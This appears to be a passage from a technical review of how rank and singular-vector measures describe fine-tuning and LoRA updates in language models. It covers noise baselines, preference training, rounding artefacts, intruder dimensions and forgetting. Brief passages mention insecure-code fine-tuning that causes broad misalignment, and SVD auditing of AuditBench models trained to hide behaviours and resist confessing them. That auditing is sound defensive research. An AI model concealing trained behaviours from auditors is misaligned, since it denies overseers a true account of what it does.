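All these methods measure success by performance on the trained task or close variants of it. In the toy problem of Li and colleagues, the first hundred parameters must sum to 1. Setting each to 0.01 satisfies this constraint, and so does setting one to 1 and the rest to 0, but any other calculation that uses those parameters may give very different results for the two choices. Similarly, the intrinsic dimension of a fine-tuning task reflects what the training examples require and does not determine how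 the model behaves on other prompts.

Training only a few parameters does not confine a change to a small set of prompts either. The 13 parameters that Morris and colleagues trained alter weights that process every input, mathematical or not. If they make the model write longer solutions, the effect might be limited to mathematics problems or extend to every conversation, and the GSM8K score would be the same. This problem is more serious in the insecure-code experiment. Its harmful and educational datasets contain the same code, so a model might need about as many dimensions to learn either one, even when only the harmful version leads to broad misalignment.

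## Measuring the rank of an update against noise

A developer can measure the rank of an update directly after training, but the result depends heavily on which measure they use. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, fine-tuned a small language model and counted the update's singular values above 1% of the largest. The count was 97% of full rank, compared with 99.6% for pure noise, which suggests a diffuse and nearly random change. But stable rank, computed from the same singular values, was 4.5 times lower for the update than for noise.

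### Five measures on one spectrum

Five measures of rank are common in this literature. In the formulas below, pᵢ = σᵢ²/(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) is direction i's share of the energy, and qᵢ = σᵢ/(σ₁ + σ₂ + …) is its share of the sum of singular values. The table gives the value of each measure for an update with one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1, and the approximate value for a 100 by 100 matrix of random numbers.

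| Measure | Formula | One 10, ninety-nine 1s | Random matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | number of σᵢ ≥ 0.01σ₁ | 100 | 99 |
| 90% energy rank | smallest k with p₁ + … + pₖ ≥ 0.9 | 81 | 51 |
| Effective rank | exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ) | 88 | 80 |
| Participation ratio | 1/Σ pᵢ² | 3.9 | 50 |
| Stable rank | Σ σᵢ²/σ₁² = 1/p₁ | 2.0 | 25 |

The update's energy is 10² + 99 × 1² = 199. All hundred singular values exceed the threshold of 0.1, so the threshold rank is 100. Ninety percent of the energy is 179.1. The strong direction contributes 100 and eighty weak ones are needed to cover the rest, so the energy rank is 81. The singular values sum to 109, so their entropy is (10/109) ln(109/10) + (99/109) ln 109 ≈ 4.48 and the effective rank is e^4.48 ≈ 88. The stable rank is the total energy divided by the strong direction's energy, or 199/100 = 1.99. The participation ratio is the inverse of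 the sum of squared energy shares. The strong direction adds 0.2525 to that sum and the other ninety-nine add 0.0025 in total, so the ratio is 1/0.255 ≈ 3.9.

The measures disagree because half the energy lies in one direction and the other half is spread over ninety-nine. Counting directions gives weak ones the same weight as strong ones. Squaring the energy shares makes the weak directions almost irrelevant, and stable rank depends only on the strongest direction's share. This update has a higher effective rank and 90% energy rank than even a matrix of random numbers.

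Small choices within a definition can also change the measured rank. Raising the threshold from 0.01σ₁ to just above 0.1σ₁ would reduce the count for this update from 100 to 1. Effective rank has a variant that uses the squared singular values, as Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Timber*. With that variant, the update's effective rank is about 20 instead of 88.

The participation ratio and stable rank are both Rényi effective ranks, R_α = (Σ pᵢ^α)^(1/(1−α)). Order 0 is the ordinary rank, order 2 is the participation ratio, and stable rank is the limit as α goes to infinity. For any matrix, R_α never increases with α, so a high rank alongside a low stable rank is not specific to fine-tuning. The informative quantity is how far each measure falls below its value for noise.

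### The noise baseline

The baseline for stable rank follows from two facts about random matrices. If the entries of an m by n matrix are independent random numbers with variance 1, its expected energy is mn. When the matrix is large, its largest singular value is close to √m + √n. The stable rank of noise is therefore about

mn/(√m + √n)²

For a square matrix, the predicted stable rank is n²/(4n) = n/4, a quarter of full rank. Other shapes give higher fractions. A 128 by 896 matrix, the shape of the key and value matrices in Qwen2.5-0.5B, has a predicted stable rank of 67, or 53% of its maximum of 128. Altaf tested the formula on the difference between two random initializations of that model and found it accurate to within 1% of full rank for every matrix shape.

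Altaf expresses each result as a gap, 1 − (update/noise), so an update that resembles noise scores 0 and a very concentrated one scores close to 1. By stable rank, the pretrained weights themselves score well above 0, and the difference between two unrelated trained models scores similarly high. A positive gap therefore doesn't show that an update is special, which would require comparing it with other trained matrices.

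### A separate baseline for LoRA

The formula above gives the wrong noise baseline for a LoRA adapter. A 4096 by 4096 noise matrix has a stable rank of about 1,024, but the stable rank of an update with r = 16 cannot exceed 16. Every such adapter would therefore have a stable rank at least 64 times lower than noise, even an untrained one with random numbers in both A and B.

The appropriate baseline is the product of two random matrices with the same shapes as B and A. When r is much smaller than the layer's width, the columns of a random B are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, as are the rows of a random A, so the r singular values of the product are close to one another. For a width of 4,096, random matrix theory gives a stable rank of about 14 when r = 16 and about 25 when r = 32. Lion and colleagues measured a stable rank of 1.06 in some matrices of a rank-32 adapter, which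 is far below what the rank limit alone would produce.

This correction also affects how to interpret the slow growth of stable rank with r that Awofeso and colleagues found. The random product's stable rank rises almost in proportion to r while r is small, but it is well below a quarter of r when r equals the full width of a square layer. Part of the slowdown at high ranks would therefore be expected even without training. The accuracy threshold in the same work concerns the stable rank of W₀ + ΔW, and neither noise baseline is suitable for that quantity.

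### Fine-tuning on instructions, articles, code and scrambled text

Altaf fully fine-tuned two small base models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, to test whether instruction training leaves a distinctive spectrum. Altaf trained each model separately on four datasets: 10,000 instructions with answers, Wikipedia articles, Python files, and the same Wikipedia articles with the words in each article shuffled. All runs used the same optimizer settings and made three passes over the data. The datasets had nearly the same number of training tokens, about 1.75 million per pass for Qwen and 1.9 million for SmolLM2.

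The table gives the measures as percentages of the maximum rank, averaged over all attention and feed-forward matrices. It includes two preference-training runs on Qwen.

| Matrix | Threshold count, Qwen | 90% energy rank, Qwen | Effective rank, Qwen | Participation ratio, Qwen | Stable rank, Qwen | Stable rank, SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 99.6 | 71.6 | 92.8 | 75.4 | 43.6 | 35.4 |
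| Pretrained weights | 97.6 | 59.0 | 84.6 | 53.7 | 17.8 | 14.0 |
| Instruction update | 97.3 | 54.1 | 81.6 | 38.1 | 9.7 | 2.5 |
| Wikipedia update | 97.2 | 53.1 | 81.0 | 36.5 | 9.3 | 2.0 |
| Code update | 97.5 | 54.3 | 81.7 | 37.4 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| Scrambled-text update | 94.1 | 44.0 | 74.5 | 20.2 | 4.2 | 0.9 |
| Preference update | 96.6 | 53.6 | 81.0 | 29.5 | 5.3 | – |
| Preference update, half the labels swapped | 96.7 | 53.7 | 81.1 | 30.4 | 5.5 | – |

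The rank of Qwen's instruction update is lower than that of noise by 2% when measured by threshold count, 12% by effective rank, 25% by energy rank, 50% by participation ratio and 78% by stable rank. The strongest direction holds 4.2% of the energy, compared with 0.6% for noise, while many weak directions hold most of the rest. The update is therefore both high-rank and concentrated, which reconciles the high direction counts reported by Biderman and colleagues with the low stable ranks in other work.

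Instruction training does not produce updates with a distinctive stable rank. On Qwen, the stable ranks of the instruction, Wikipedia and code updates differ by less than half a percentage point. On SmolLM2, the training data has a clearer effect, but the stable rank for instructions falls between those for Wikipedia and code. Random variation between runs does not explain the SmolLM2 differences, since repeating a run with another seed and data sample changed its stable rank by at most 0.03 points.

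The code runs took about 700 optimizer steps, compared with 1,840 for the instruction runs, because Python files are long. Altaf also trained on code for as many steps as on instructions, which required 2.5 to 2.7 times more code. This raised the stable rank to 11.4% on Qwen and 4.2% on SmolLM2, moving it further from the values for the instruction runs. The spectrum therefore reflects the amount of training as well as the content of the data.

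Scrambled text gave the most concentrated update on both models, with 9% of the energy in a single direction on Qwen and 21% on SmolLM2. This counts against treating low rank as a sign that a model has learned something small and targeted. The scrambled articles contain little to learn beyond word frequencies, and the model fitted them badly, with a training loss of 5.4 compared with 2.2 for the intact articles. Altaf tested whether the strong direction just pushes the model towards frequent words. It aligned with word frequency in late layers, but so did the strongest directions of the instruction and code updates, so the extra concentration remains unexplained.

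The data had more influence on the update's directions than on its spectrum. Altaf measured the overlap between the 16 strongest output directions of two updates. Identical subspaces score 1, and random ones score 0.02 to 0.04. On SmolLM2, repeated runs on the same kind of data scored 0.34 to 0.51, while runs on different data scored 0.12 to 0.13.

### Preference training with half the labels swapped

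The preference runs in the table are the clearest test of whether the spectrum reflects what a model has learned. They start from instruction-trained Qwen and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the one labelled as better. For the control, Altaf used the same 10,000 pairs but swapped the labels in a random half, which left no consistent preference to learn.

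On about 190 new pairs, the model trained on real labels favoured the better answer 65% of the time, and a repeat with another seed reached 74%. The control, trained on swapped labels, was at chance, with 51%. The stable ranks of the two updates were similar, at 5.3% and 5.5%, and the updates were equal in size. None of the five measures would let a forecaster tell which model had learned something. The training loss would have helped, since it averaged 0.69 with real labels and 0.83 with swapped ones.

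The overlap of strong directions didn't separate the runs either. The real update overlapped about as much with the control (0.27) as with its own repeat (0.28). But overlap ignores sign, and swapping a label reverses the direction in which that pair pushes the weights. The cosine between whole updates keeps the sign. It was 0.084 between the two real runs, 0.040 between the first real run and the control, and 0.001 between the second and the control. Some of this agreement comes from shared training pairs, because the control used all the pairs from the first real run but only 16% of those from the second.

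This experiment covers one small model and fairly weak preference learning, so stronger training might still leave a recognizable spectrum. Even so, the result means that anyone who links a spectral feature to alignment, including developers of classifiers that use stable rank to screen adapters, needs to show that the feature disappears when the alignment content is removed.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, reached a different conclusion about the role of supervision. They tracked LoRA updates with r = 64 during preference training and found that the effective rank fell early, partly recovered and then levelled off, as a few strong directions separated from a tail of weaker ones that persisted. The same general pattern appeared in 12 combinations of model, algorithm and data. From experiments with corrupted supervision, they concluded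 that a coherent match between prompts and preferences helps this structure to form. The two findings may be compatible, because Altaf's control kept every prompt with its own answers and changed only the labels. But Zhang and colleagues made no comparison with ordinary text, so the strong directions and tail could be a feature of fine-tuning in general.

### Rounding and unrelated checkpoints

Before interpreting any of these numbers, one should check that the update reflects training rather than rounding. Developers usually release weights in bf16, a 16-bit format with eight significant bits. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a change smaller than half of that is rounded away. Altaf used a learning rate of 0.00002 for most runs, and a typical optimizer step at that rate would be too small to change such a weight. A first round of experiments stored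 the weights in bf16 during training. Between 77 and 98% of the weights never changed, and the measured update was a product of rounding. The later runs stored the weights in 32 bits, and at most about one weight in 100,000 remained unchanged.

The simplest test is to count the entries of ΔW that are exactly zero. Altaf applied it to 13 released pairs of models. In most, only a few percent of entries were zero, but 14% were in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 instruct model. In OLMo 2 1B, whose developers publish each stage of training, 39% were zero for the preference stage and 52% for the reinforcement-learning stage. Only 13% and 3% of the directions in those two stages, respectively, were stronger than rounding alone could create. Rounding adds many tiny singular values, which inflate a count of singular values above a threshold but hardly affect stable rank. A report of a nearly full-rank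 update should therefore state its numerical tolerance. Altaf says Mukherjee and colleagues did not do so for their figure of over 99%.

A developer can also subtract the wrong base model. The instruction-trained OLMo 2 1B comes from an intermediate checkpoint on a separate branch, and the cosine between the two sets of weights is 0.995. The main release of the base model is the obvious candidate for the parent, but its cosine with the instruction-trained model is 0.00 in all 112 matrices, so the two don't share a starting point. Subtracting the main release still gives an update with a plausible stable rank, 7.7% of the maximum, compared with 8.0% for the true update and 33.6% for noise. No rank measure would reveal the mistake, but the cosine does, and it takes almost no compute.

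Across the 13 pairs, the threshold count ranged from 91 to 99% of full rank, and stable rank was 1.6 to 27 times lower than that of noise. The instruct models did not differ consistently from those specialized in code or mathematics. The code version of Qwen2.5-0.5B had a more concentrated update than the instruct version, but at 1.5 billion parameters the instruct version's update was more concentrated.

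### Effective rank and the superficial alignment hypothesis

Some researchers have used rank to judge how deeply post-training changes a model. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment mainly teaches it which style and format to use. Wu and colleagues looked for evidence by comparing the effective rank of the full weight matrices in released Llama and Qwen3 models before and after post-training. The effective rank barely changed, and in one attention matrix in Qwen3-14B it was 935 in both versions. They inferred that post-training largely preserves the structure of the weights and is therefore superficial.

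This inference holds only if a deep change would have moved the effective rank, which is doubtful. By Weyl's inequality, adding ΔW to W₀ shifts each singular value by at most the largest singular value of ΔW, so a small update barely changes the large ones. Effective rank also depends only on the singular values, so a pure rotation of the singular vectors would leave it unchanged.

In *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, He and Cao (2025) compared Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with two post-trained versions. They found that post-training had multiplied the main singular values of each matrix by nearly the same factor and applied nearly the same rotation to the left and right singular vectors. They argue that the rotation encodes what post-training taught the model. Effective rank doesn't change when all singular values are multiplied by one factor or when the singular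 vectors are rotated, so if they are right, it can't detect what the model learned.

The regular scaling may result from the updates being small. He and Cao contrast it with the irregular differences between Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, but Altaf measured the update between those two models at 156% of the size of the original weights, compared with 1 to 13% for ordinary instruct updates. A fairer comparison would use a random update of the same size as the post-training update.

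Altaf compared the post-training update with a random one of equal size in seven pairs of base and instruct models. Both changed the effective rank of the weights by at most 0.5%, but the real update changed it 1.6 to 3.8 times less than the random one. The real update therefore has some structure, but it is only visible in comparison with a random update.

The base Qwen3-0.6B model solved 59.5% of the GSM8K problems. The real update, which produced the instruct model, raised this to 64.5% and changed the model's effective rank by 0.13%. Random updates of the same size changed the effective rank by only 0.5%, but the model then solved 4.1% of the problems in one draw and 4.8% in another.

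Altaf also tested an update with the same singular values as the real one but random directions. It matched the real update in size and on all five rank measures, yet the model's accuracy was 5.8%. This suggests that the spectrum does not determine whether the model still works, let alone how well it generalizes.

The instruct model scored 64.5% using its own chat format, while the base model used a plain one, so the two should be compared with care. With the plain format, the base model plus the real update scored only 19.9%, largely because it wrote long answers that hit the length limit. Among finished answers, 42% were correct with the real update and 7 to 8% with the random ones, so the difference is large in either format. The test covers one model and one task.

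These results show that the effective rank of the weights cannot settle whether post-training is deep. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) replaces rank with the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score when it has access to the model. For mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, programs of a few kilobytes could adapt a pretrained model to perform well. Across training checkpoints, strong performance often required programs of megabytes to gigabytes after pretraining, but less than a kilobyte after post-training. Like intrinsic dimension, and unlike rank, this measure ties the size of a change to a performance target.

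### Editing the spectrum

If singular values carried information about generalization, changing them should change behaviour in predictable ways. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained the same base model twice with DPO, once mostly on tasks with short, direct solutions and once with more tasks that require several steps of reasoning. They then split the adapters into a head, made of the 16 strongest directions, and a tail with the rest. Adding only the tail to the base model barely changed its behaviour, and the head produced most of the visible change. When they combined the head of one run with the tail of the other, the model behaved more like the run that supplied the head.

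The head is also the larger change by construction, and both parts were applied at their original strengths. Testing a tail scaled up to the head's energy would show whether the directions or the size made the difference. The effect on generalization also varied between runs. In the run with more multi-step tasks, the head alone did better on unfamiliar problems than the full adapter, but in the run on direct tasks it did poorly on them. Restricting training to the head did not recover the full solution, especially on unfamiliar problems, so the tail seems to matter during learning even though it does little by itself.

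*SVD on weight differences for model auditing* describes a possible use for the strongest direction. It tests models from AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, also trained to resist confessing it. Cutting each weight difference to rank one could isolate the hidden behaviour and discard the training against confession. The method is a proof of concept, but an auditor can try it without knowing in advance what to look for.

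Wu and colleagues edit the opposite end of the spectrum. Their method, Timber, computes the effective rank of the update, keeps that many of the strongest directions at full strength, and multiplies the others by a factor λ, such as 0.2. They intended this to restore some of the variety in the base model's answers. Average scores on five benchmarks rose by 0.38 to 1.71 points in all seven models they tested. But most of the increase for Llama-3.1-8B came from one test of common sense, and most of the increase for Qwen3-0.6B came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions.

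Timber changes the update very little. The update's effective rank is close to that of noise, so the cutoff is high. On Qwen3-0.6B, Timber leaves 98.9% of the energy at full strength. Altaf compared Timber with scaling down the whole update, using all 1,319 GSM8K test problems and eight sampled answers per problem. The last column gives the change in how often at least one of the eight answers was correct.

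| Edit to Qwen3-0.6B | Change in accuracy, points | Change with eight attempts, points |
|---|---|---|
| Timber, λ = 0.2 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Timber, λ = 0.5 | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| Stable rank as the cutoff, λ = 0.5 | +0.6 | +1.8 |
| Whole update × 0.75 on average | +3.4 | +2.7 |

The uncertainty ranges for both Timber rows include zero. Scaling the whole update by about 0.75 shrinks it as much as the edit with the stable-rank cutoff does, and it gave a larger gain without any spectral calculation. Wu and colleagues had reported a gain of 5.1 points for this model on GPQA-Diamond. Altaf found changes of less than one point for Timber, with an uncertainty of about three points either way, though the prompts and length limits differed from the original ones. The larger edits lowered accuracy on GPQA-Diamond by 3 to 5 points.

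Uniform scaling does not always improve a model either. When Wu and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.2-1B, a factor of 0.95 raised the average score slightly, from 27.60 to 27.85, but a factor of 0.80 lowered it to 25.96. Timber reached 28.32. Irsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025) study this kind of partial adaptation because instruct models may lose knowledge in post-training. The best scaling factor appears to depend on the model and the task, and developers can find it by testing a few values, so any edit based on the spectrum should have to beat that procedure.

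In *Spectral Surgery*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026) keep the directions of a trained LoRA adapter and change only its singular values. They estimate the importance of each direction from the gradient G of the loss on 128 calibration examples. The quantity uₖᵀGvₖ gives the change in loss per unit increase in singular value σₖ. They then strengthen some directions, weaken others, and rescale the singular values to keep their sum the same. This changes about 1,000 numbers in total. As a control, they strengthen and weaken the same number of directions, chosen at random.

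Tian and colleagues tested adapters with r = 16 on two models and four tasks. Random reweighting beat the unedited adapter in five of the eight cases, tied in one and did worse in two. The differences were at most 0.7 percentage points, and the gain on the programming test was one extra problem out of 164. They take this as a sign that training distributes strength among directions inefficiently. The simpler reading is that moderate changes to the singular values often have no effect that these tests can detect. If so, adapters with visibly different spectra can be equally accurate, which limits what the spectrum can predict.

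Targeted changes had much larger effects. One version of the gradient method raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a common-sense test from 74.0% to 78.4%, but cut Qwen3-8B's score on a test of strict instruction following from 59.0% to 17.3%. The edited adapters kept their original directions and sum of singular values. Performance therefore depended on which directions became stronger, which a measure of only how evenly the strength is spread would not show.

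### The effective rank of the base model

If a base model's spectrum indicated how well it would fine-tune, developers could use it to choose a model. Earlier studies had linked poor performance in small models to a low effective rank in the unembedding matrix, which converts a model's final activations into scores for each possible next token. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) tested this link in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* by pretraining 108 models. The models had 4 to 75 million parameters outside the embeddings and were trained on 8 to 128 billion tokens. The researchers systematically varied the batch size, weight decay and learning rate.

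The best models often had a high effective rank, but so did many poor ones. Among the 28-million-parameter models with a pretraining loss near 5, the effective rank ranged from 40 to 80. Training choices explain much of this variation. As batch size grew, the effective rank rose consistently, while the loss first improved and then worsened. Stronger weight decay also raised the effective rank, but the smallest models performed best with weak decay. The pretraining loss predicted performance on text from unfamiliar sources better than the effective rank did.

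Kulkarni and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on Python code. Neither effective rank nor pretraining loss reliably predicted how well the models did, and some models with an equal or higher effective rank did substantially worse than others. Low effective rank better predicted damage from compression, since the models with the most collapsed spectra degraded most when stored at lower precision. All these models are tiny by current standards, and the study covers only one matrix of the base model, so it doesn't rule out a relationship between effective rank and fine-tuning performance in larger models or other layers.

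Forgetting was also largely independent of the effective rank. After fine-tuning, the models had similar losses on their pretraining data, whatever their losses had been before. The loss increased slightly more in models with a higher effective rank, but it also increased more in models that started with a lower loss, because it had further to rise to reach a similar level.

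## Finding new singular vectors and predicting forgetting

Measures of rank ignore the directions in which an update acts, but those directions are useful for predicting forgetting. A developer can compare a weight matrix before and after fine-tuning to check for new singular vectors with large singular values. The number of these new vectors closely tracks forgetting among LoRA adapters, but it is a poor predictor of differences in forgetting between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

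### Which directions an update uses

Hu and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind on GPT-3. They measured how strong the query matrix W from layer 48 of 96 already was in the directions used by the update. If the columns of U and V are the update's output and input directions, UᵀWV is the part of W that maps those input directions to those output directions. They calculated its Frobenius norm, the square root of the energy, and repeated the calculation with W's own strongest directions and with random ones.

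| Quantity | r = 4 | r = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| W in the update's directions | 0.32 | 1.90 |
| W in its own strongest directions | 21.67 | 37.71 |
| W in random directions | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| The update itself | 6.91 | 3.57 |

The whole matrix has 12,288 rows and columns and a norm of 61.95. A set of r random directions should capture r/12,288 of that norm, which gives the 0.02 in the table for r = 4. W is 16 times as strong in the update's directions as in random ones, but almost 70 times weaker than in its own leading directions. Hu and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning amplifies features the model had learned but did not emphasize. They put the amplification at 6.91/0.32, or about 21.5, for r = 4. The ratio is only 1.9 for r = 64, because 64 directions capture more of W and the update is smaller.

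A large amplification factor alone is not evidence of amplification. A random update with a norm of 6.91 would have a factor of about 350, because W has almost no strength in random directions. The evidence is the difference between 0.32 and 0.02.

The table also shows that the update is strong in directions where W is weak. If the update is strong enough, the sum of the two matrices will have a leading direction that W lacked.

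### Counting intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues call such a direction an intruder dimension. To count intruder dimensions, they compute the singular value decomposition of both the original and the fine-tuned matrix, and take the k output singular vectors of the fine-tuned matrix with the largest singular values. They compare each of these with every output singular vector of the original matrix and record the highest cosine similarity, ignoring sign. If that similarity is below a threshold ε, the vector is an intruder dimension. The total for a model is the sum over its weight matrices.

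The singular vectors of a full-rank square matrix span the whole space, so any new vector is a mixture of the original ones. It can still resemble none of them if the mixture is even enough. In 4,096 dimensions, an equal mixture has a cosine of 1/√4096 ≈ 0.016 with each original vector, and the best match for a random direction is typically about 0.06. A threshold of ε = 0.5 is therefore lenient, since a vector can count as new with almost a quarter of its squared length along a single original direction.

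Shuttleworth and colleagues mostly used k = 10 and varied ε. Fully fine-tuned models had almost no intruders among their ten leading vectors, even with ε between 0.6 and 0.9. LLaMA2-7B models fine-tuned with LoRA had intruders at ranks up to 256, but a mathematics adapter with r = 2048 had none. In RoBERTa-base, intruders appeared consistently for r up to 16. Repeating the training with five random seeds hardly changed the counts, and four variants of LoRA also produced intruders.

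When Shuttleworth and colleagues looked beyond the leading vectors, LoRA still generally had more intruders than full fine-tuning. The main exception was LLaMA2-7B trained on code, where the two methods had similar distributions. They attribute this to the large shift from ordinary language to code. The difference in counts is clearest when k is small.

Comparing vectors one at a time can also produce false positives. When several original singular values are nearly equal, a tiny change can mix their vectors. An equal mixture of five has a cosine of 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 with each, so it counts as an intruder at ε = 0.5 even though it lies in their span. *VeFA* (2025) avoids this by defining intruders through the subspaces that the singular vectors span. But the singular vectors of a full-rank matrix span the whole space, so a useful comparison has to single out those with large singular values.

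### Why LoRA creates them

If W is a diagonal matrix with entries 3, 2, 1 and 0, adding an update of strength θ along the fourth direction gives a matrix with singular values 3, 2, 1 and θ. The new direction ranks last while θ is below 1 and becomes the top singular vector once θ exceeds 3. Real matrices rarely have a direction with singular value zero, but the same thing happens if a hundred very weak directions replace the fourth one and the update lies along an equal mixture of them. The new top vector then has a cosine of only 0.1 with each of the hundred, so it is an intruder.

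The distribution of energy matters as much as its amount. With θ = 4, the update has an energy of 16 in one direction, which is enough to overtake the 3. If the same energy is spread evenly over 16 directions, each has a strength of 1 and none overtakes the 3.

LoRA concentrates energy partly because its update is the product of two matrices, B and A. If B and A each have singular values 2 and 1, the stronger direction holds 80% of the energy in each. If their directions line up, the product has singular values 4 and 1, and the stronger direction holds 94%. When Shuttleworth and colleagues froze A with all its singular values equal and trained only B, the number of leading intruders fell sharply.

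Intruders also develop gradually. In one matrix tracked through training, the new vector moved up the ranking as its singular value grew, and its direction kept changing. Higher learning rates produced more intruders, as did larger datasets up to a point, at least with r = 8.

The near-absence of intruders at r = 64 may be partly due to a lower learning rate. The main RoBERTa runs used α = 2r and kept the product of α and the learning rate at 0.0024, so the adapter with r = 8 trained at a learning rate of 0.00015 and the one with r = 64 at about 0.00002.

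In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) varied the two settings separately on Mistral-7B, again with α = 2r, and measured the share of weight matrices with an intruder.

| Adapter rank r | Learning rate | Matrices with an intruder |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0002 | 49% |
| 64 | 0.0002 | 66% |
| 256 | 0.0002 | 91% |
| 256 | 0.0001 | 27% |
| 256 | 0.00005 | 3% |

At a fixed learning rate, a higher rank produced more intruders. A developer who raises r to avoid them may get more of them unless they also lower the learning rate. The scaling convention matters too. On Qwen2.5-7B with r = 64, dividing α by √r instead of r raised the share from 1% to 66%.

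### A threshold for each layer

In the toy case the update had to exceed the largest singular value of W. A random direction in a large matrix overlaps slightly with thousands of existing ones, including strong ones, so it can emerge as a new leading vector at a lower strength. Xie and Alanwar derived a formula for that strength:

s* = θ̄ / (γσ₁(BA))

The denominator is the strength of the update's strongest direction, which is the largest singular value of the trained product, σ₁(BA), times LoRA's scaling factor γ = α/r. The numerator θ̄ is the critical strength, which depends only on the original matrix. Multiplying the whole update by their ratio, s*, would bring it to the strength at which an intruder appears. The developer uses the adapter at a multiplier of 1, so if s* is below 1, the layer should already contain an intruder.

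For a square matrix with singular values σ₁ to σₚ, the critical strength is

θ̄ = 1/φ(z₀), where φ(z) = (1/p) Σ z/(z² − σᵢ²)

and z₀ is a point just above σ₁. The formula comes from an exact equation for the singular values of W + θuvᵀ, which involves the overlap of u and v with every singular vector of W. For random directions, each squared overlap is close to 1/p and the remaining terms cancel on average, which leaves φ(λ) = 1/θ for a new singular value λ. Above the spectrum, φ decreases as λ grows, so the equation has a solution beyond z₀ only if θ is greater than 1/φ(z₀). For a rectangular matrix, θ̄ = 1/√D(z₀), where D(z) = φ(z)[cφ(z) + (1 − c)/z] and c is the shorter side divided by the longer.

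Suppose a 4096 by 4096 matrix has singular values evenly spaced from 0 to 3. If z₀ is 3.03, 1% above the largest singular value, the average of the 4,096 terms is φ = 0.886, so θ̄ = 1.13. An adapter with r = 16 and α = 32 has γ = 2. If σ₁(BA) = 0.4, the update's strongest direction has strength 0.8 and s* = 1.13/0.8 ≈ 1.41. The formula predicts no intruder at the deployed strength, but it predicts one if the developer makes the update about 41% stronger. If σ₁(BA) = 0.7, the strength is 1.4 and s* is 0.81, so the intruder should already be present at the deployed strength. The toy condition would put the strength threshold at 3 in both cases.

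The result depends on the choice of z₀ because φ becomes infinite at σ₁. In this example, moving z₀ from 0.01% to 3% above σ₁ raises θ̄ from 0.52 to 1.42, a factor of 2.7. On five real language models, the median factor for the same range was 2.2 to 2.4. Xie and Alanwar had decided beforehand to abandon the prediction if this factor exceeded 10. They correctly describe the law as having no fitted parameters, but the choice of z₀ can still change the result twofold, which matters because a prediction counts as successful if it is within a factor of two.

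### Testing the threshold

To measure the true thresholds, Xie and Alanwar rescaled each trained update over a hundredfold range and recorded the first strength at which one of the ten leading vectors was an intruder at ε = 0.5. They trained 18 adapters on seven base models, mostly with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which gave 9,840 scans of individual matrices. The predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the measured one in 82% of the scans, above the 70% they had set as a passing mark. Within an adapter, the predicted and measured thresholds had an average rank correlation of 0.66.

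A simple baseline does about as well as the formula's 82%. Each adapter's median measured threshold, used as the prediction for all its matrices, is within a factor of two for 83% of matrices, because the layers of one adapter tend to have similar thresholds. But finding the median requires the scans that the formula is supposed to replace, and a constant can't rank layers. Given one layer with an intruder at the deployed strength and one without, the formula ranks them correctly 89% of the time on average (an AUC of 0.89), whereas a constant would be right half the time.

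Ranking the thresholds doesn't require the full formula. Replacing θ̄ with the largest singular value of W, as in the toy condition, predicted only 71% of thresholds to within a factor of two, but the rank correlation was 0.72, slightly higher than the formula's.

The formula did worst on matrices where a few original singular values stand far above the rest. A new singular vector can enter the top ten there without its singular value exceeding the largest original one. Xie and Alanwar had also computed a version that excludes isolated large values. It raised the average rank correlation to 0.90, but its predicted thresholds were too low. The geometric mean of the two versions was within a factor of two for 98% of matrices. They chose this combination after seeing their own results, so the better test is on six adapters they downloaded from other developers. There, it was within a factor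 of two for 99.7% of matrices, with an average rank correlation of 0.90.

Trained updates generally produced intruders at strengths 1.2 to 1.5 times lower than the formula predicts for random directions. Xie and Alanwar closed most of this gap by using each update's measured overlaps with the original vectors and allowing any of its directions, not just the strongest, to emerge first.

They also built artificial updates of equal size for about 24 matrices in Qwen2.5-7B. Updates concentrated in one random direction created an intruder in every matrix, at almost exactly the predicted strength. Spreading the same energy over 16 random directions tripled the strength needed. Updates along W's own leading directions created no intruder at any strength, however concentrated they were. A concentrated update aligned with weaker original directions did produce a new leading singular value, but its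 vector resembled an original one, so it did not count as an intruder. Predicting intruders therefore requires the update's directions as well as its spectrum.

The same calculation explains why new singular vectors are nearly absent after full fine-tuning. In fully fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the participation ratio of the update was about 385 and 345, and the strongest new direction was typically 100 to 200 times too weak to cross the threshold. Xie and Alanwar attribute this to the update's energy being spread over many directions, but the size of the update probably matters too. With a participation ratio of 385, the strongest direction must hold at least 1/385 of the energy, so concentrating the whole update in that direction would strengthen it at most √385 ≈ 20 times. It would still fall well short of the threshold, unless much of the update lay along W's leading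 directions, which the measurement excluded.

Once an adapter is trained, a developer can count intruders directly by adding the update to W and decomposing the result. The formula is more useful before training, when θ̄ is already known. Forecasting with it requires an estimate of how strong the update will become, which Xie and Alanwar take from an earlier run.

### LoRA learns less and forgets less

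Before anyone counted intruders, Biderman and colleagues (2024) found that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning. How much less it forgot depended on the subject. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, LLaMA2-7B averaged 0.545 on the three tests of older abilities with full fine-tuning and 0.617 with LoRA at r = 256. After training on mathematical text, the corresponding scores were almost equal, at 0.613 and 0.616, although full fine-tuning had learned much more, scoring 0.293 on GSM8K against LoRA's 0.203. Lower adapter ranks generally learned less and forgot less, so the choice of r traded new learning against retention of older abilities.

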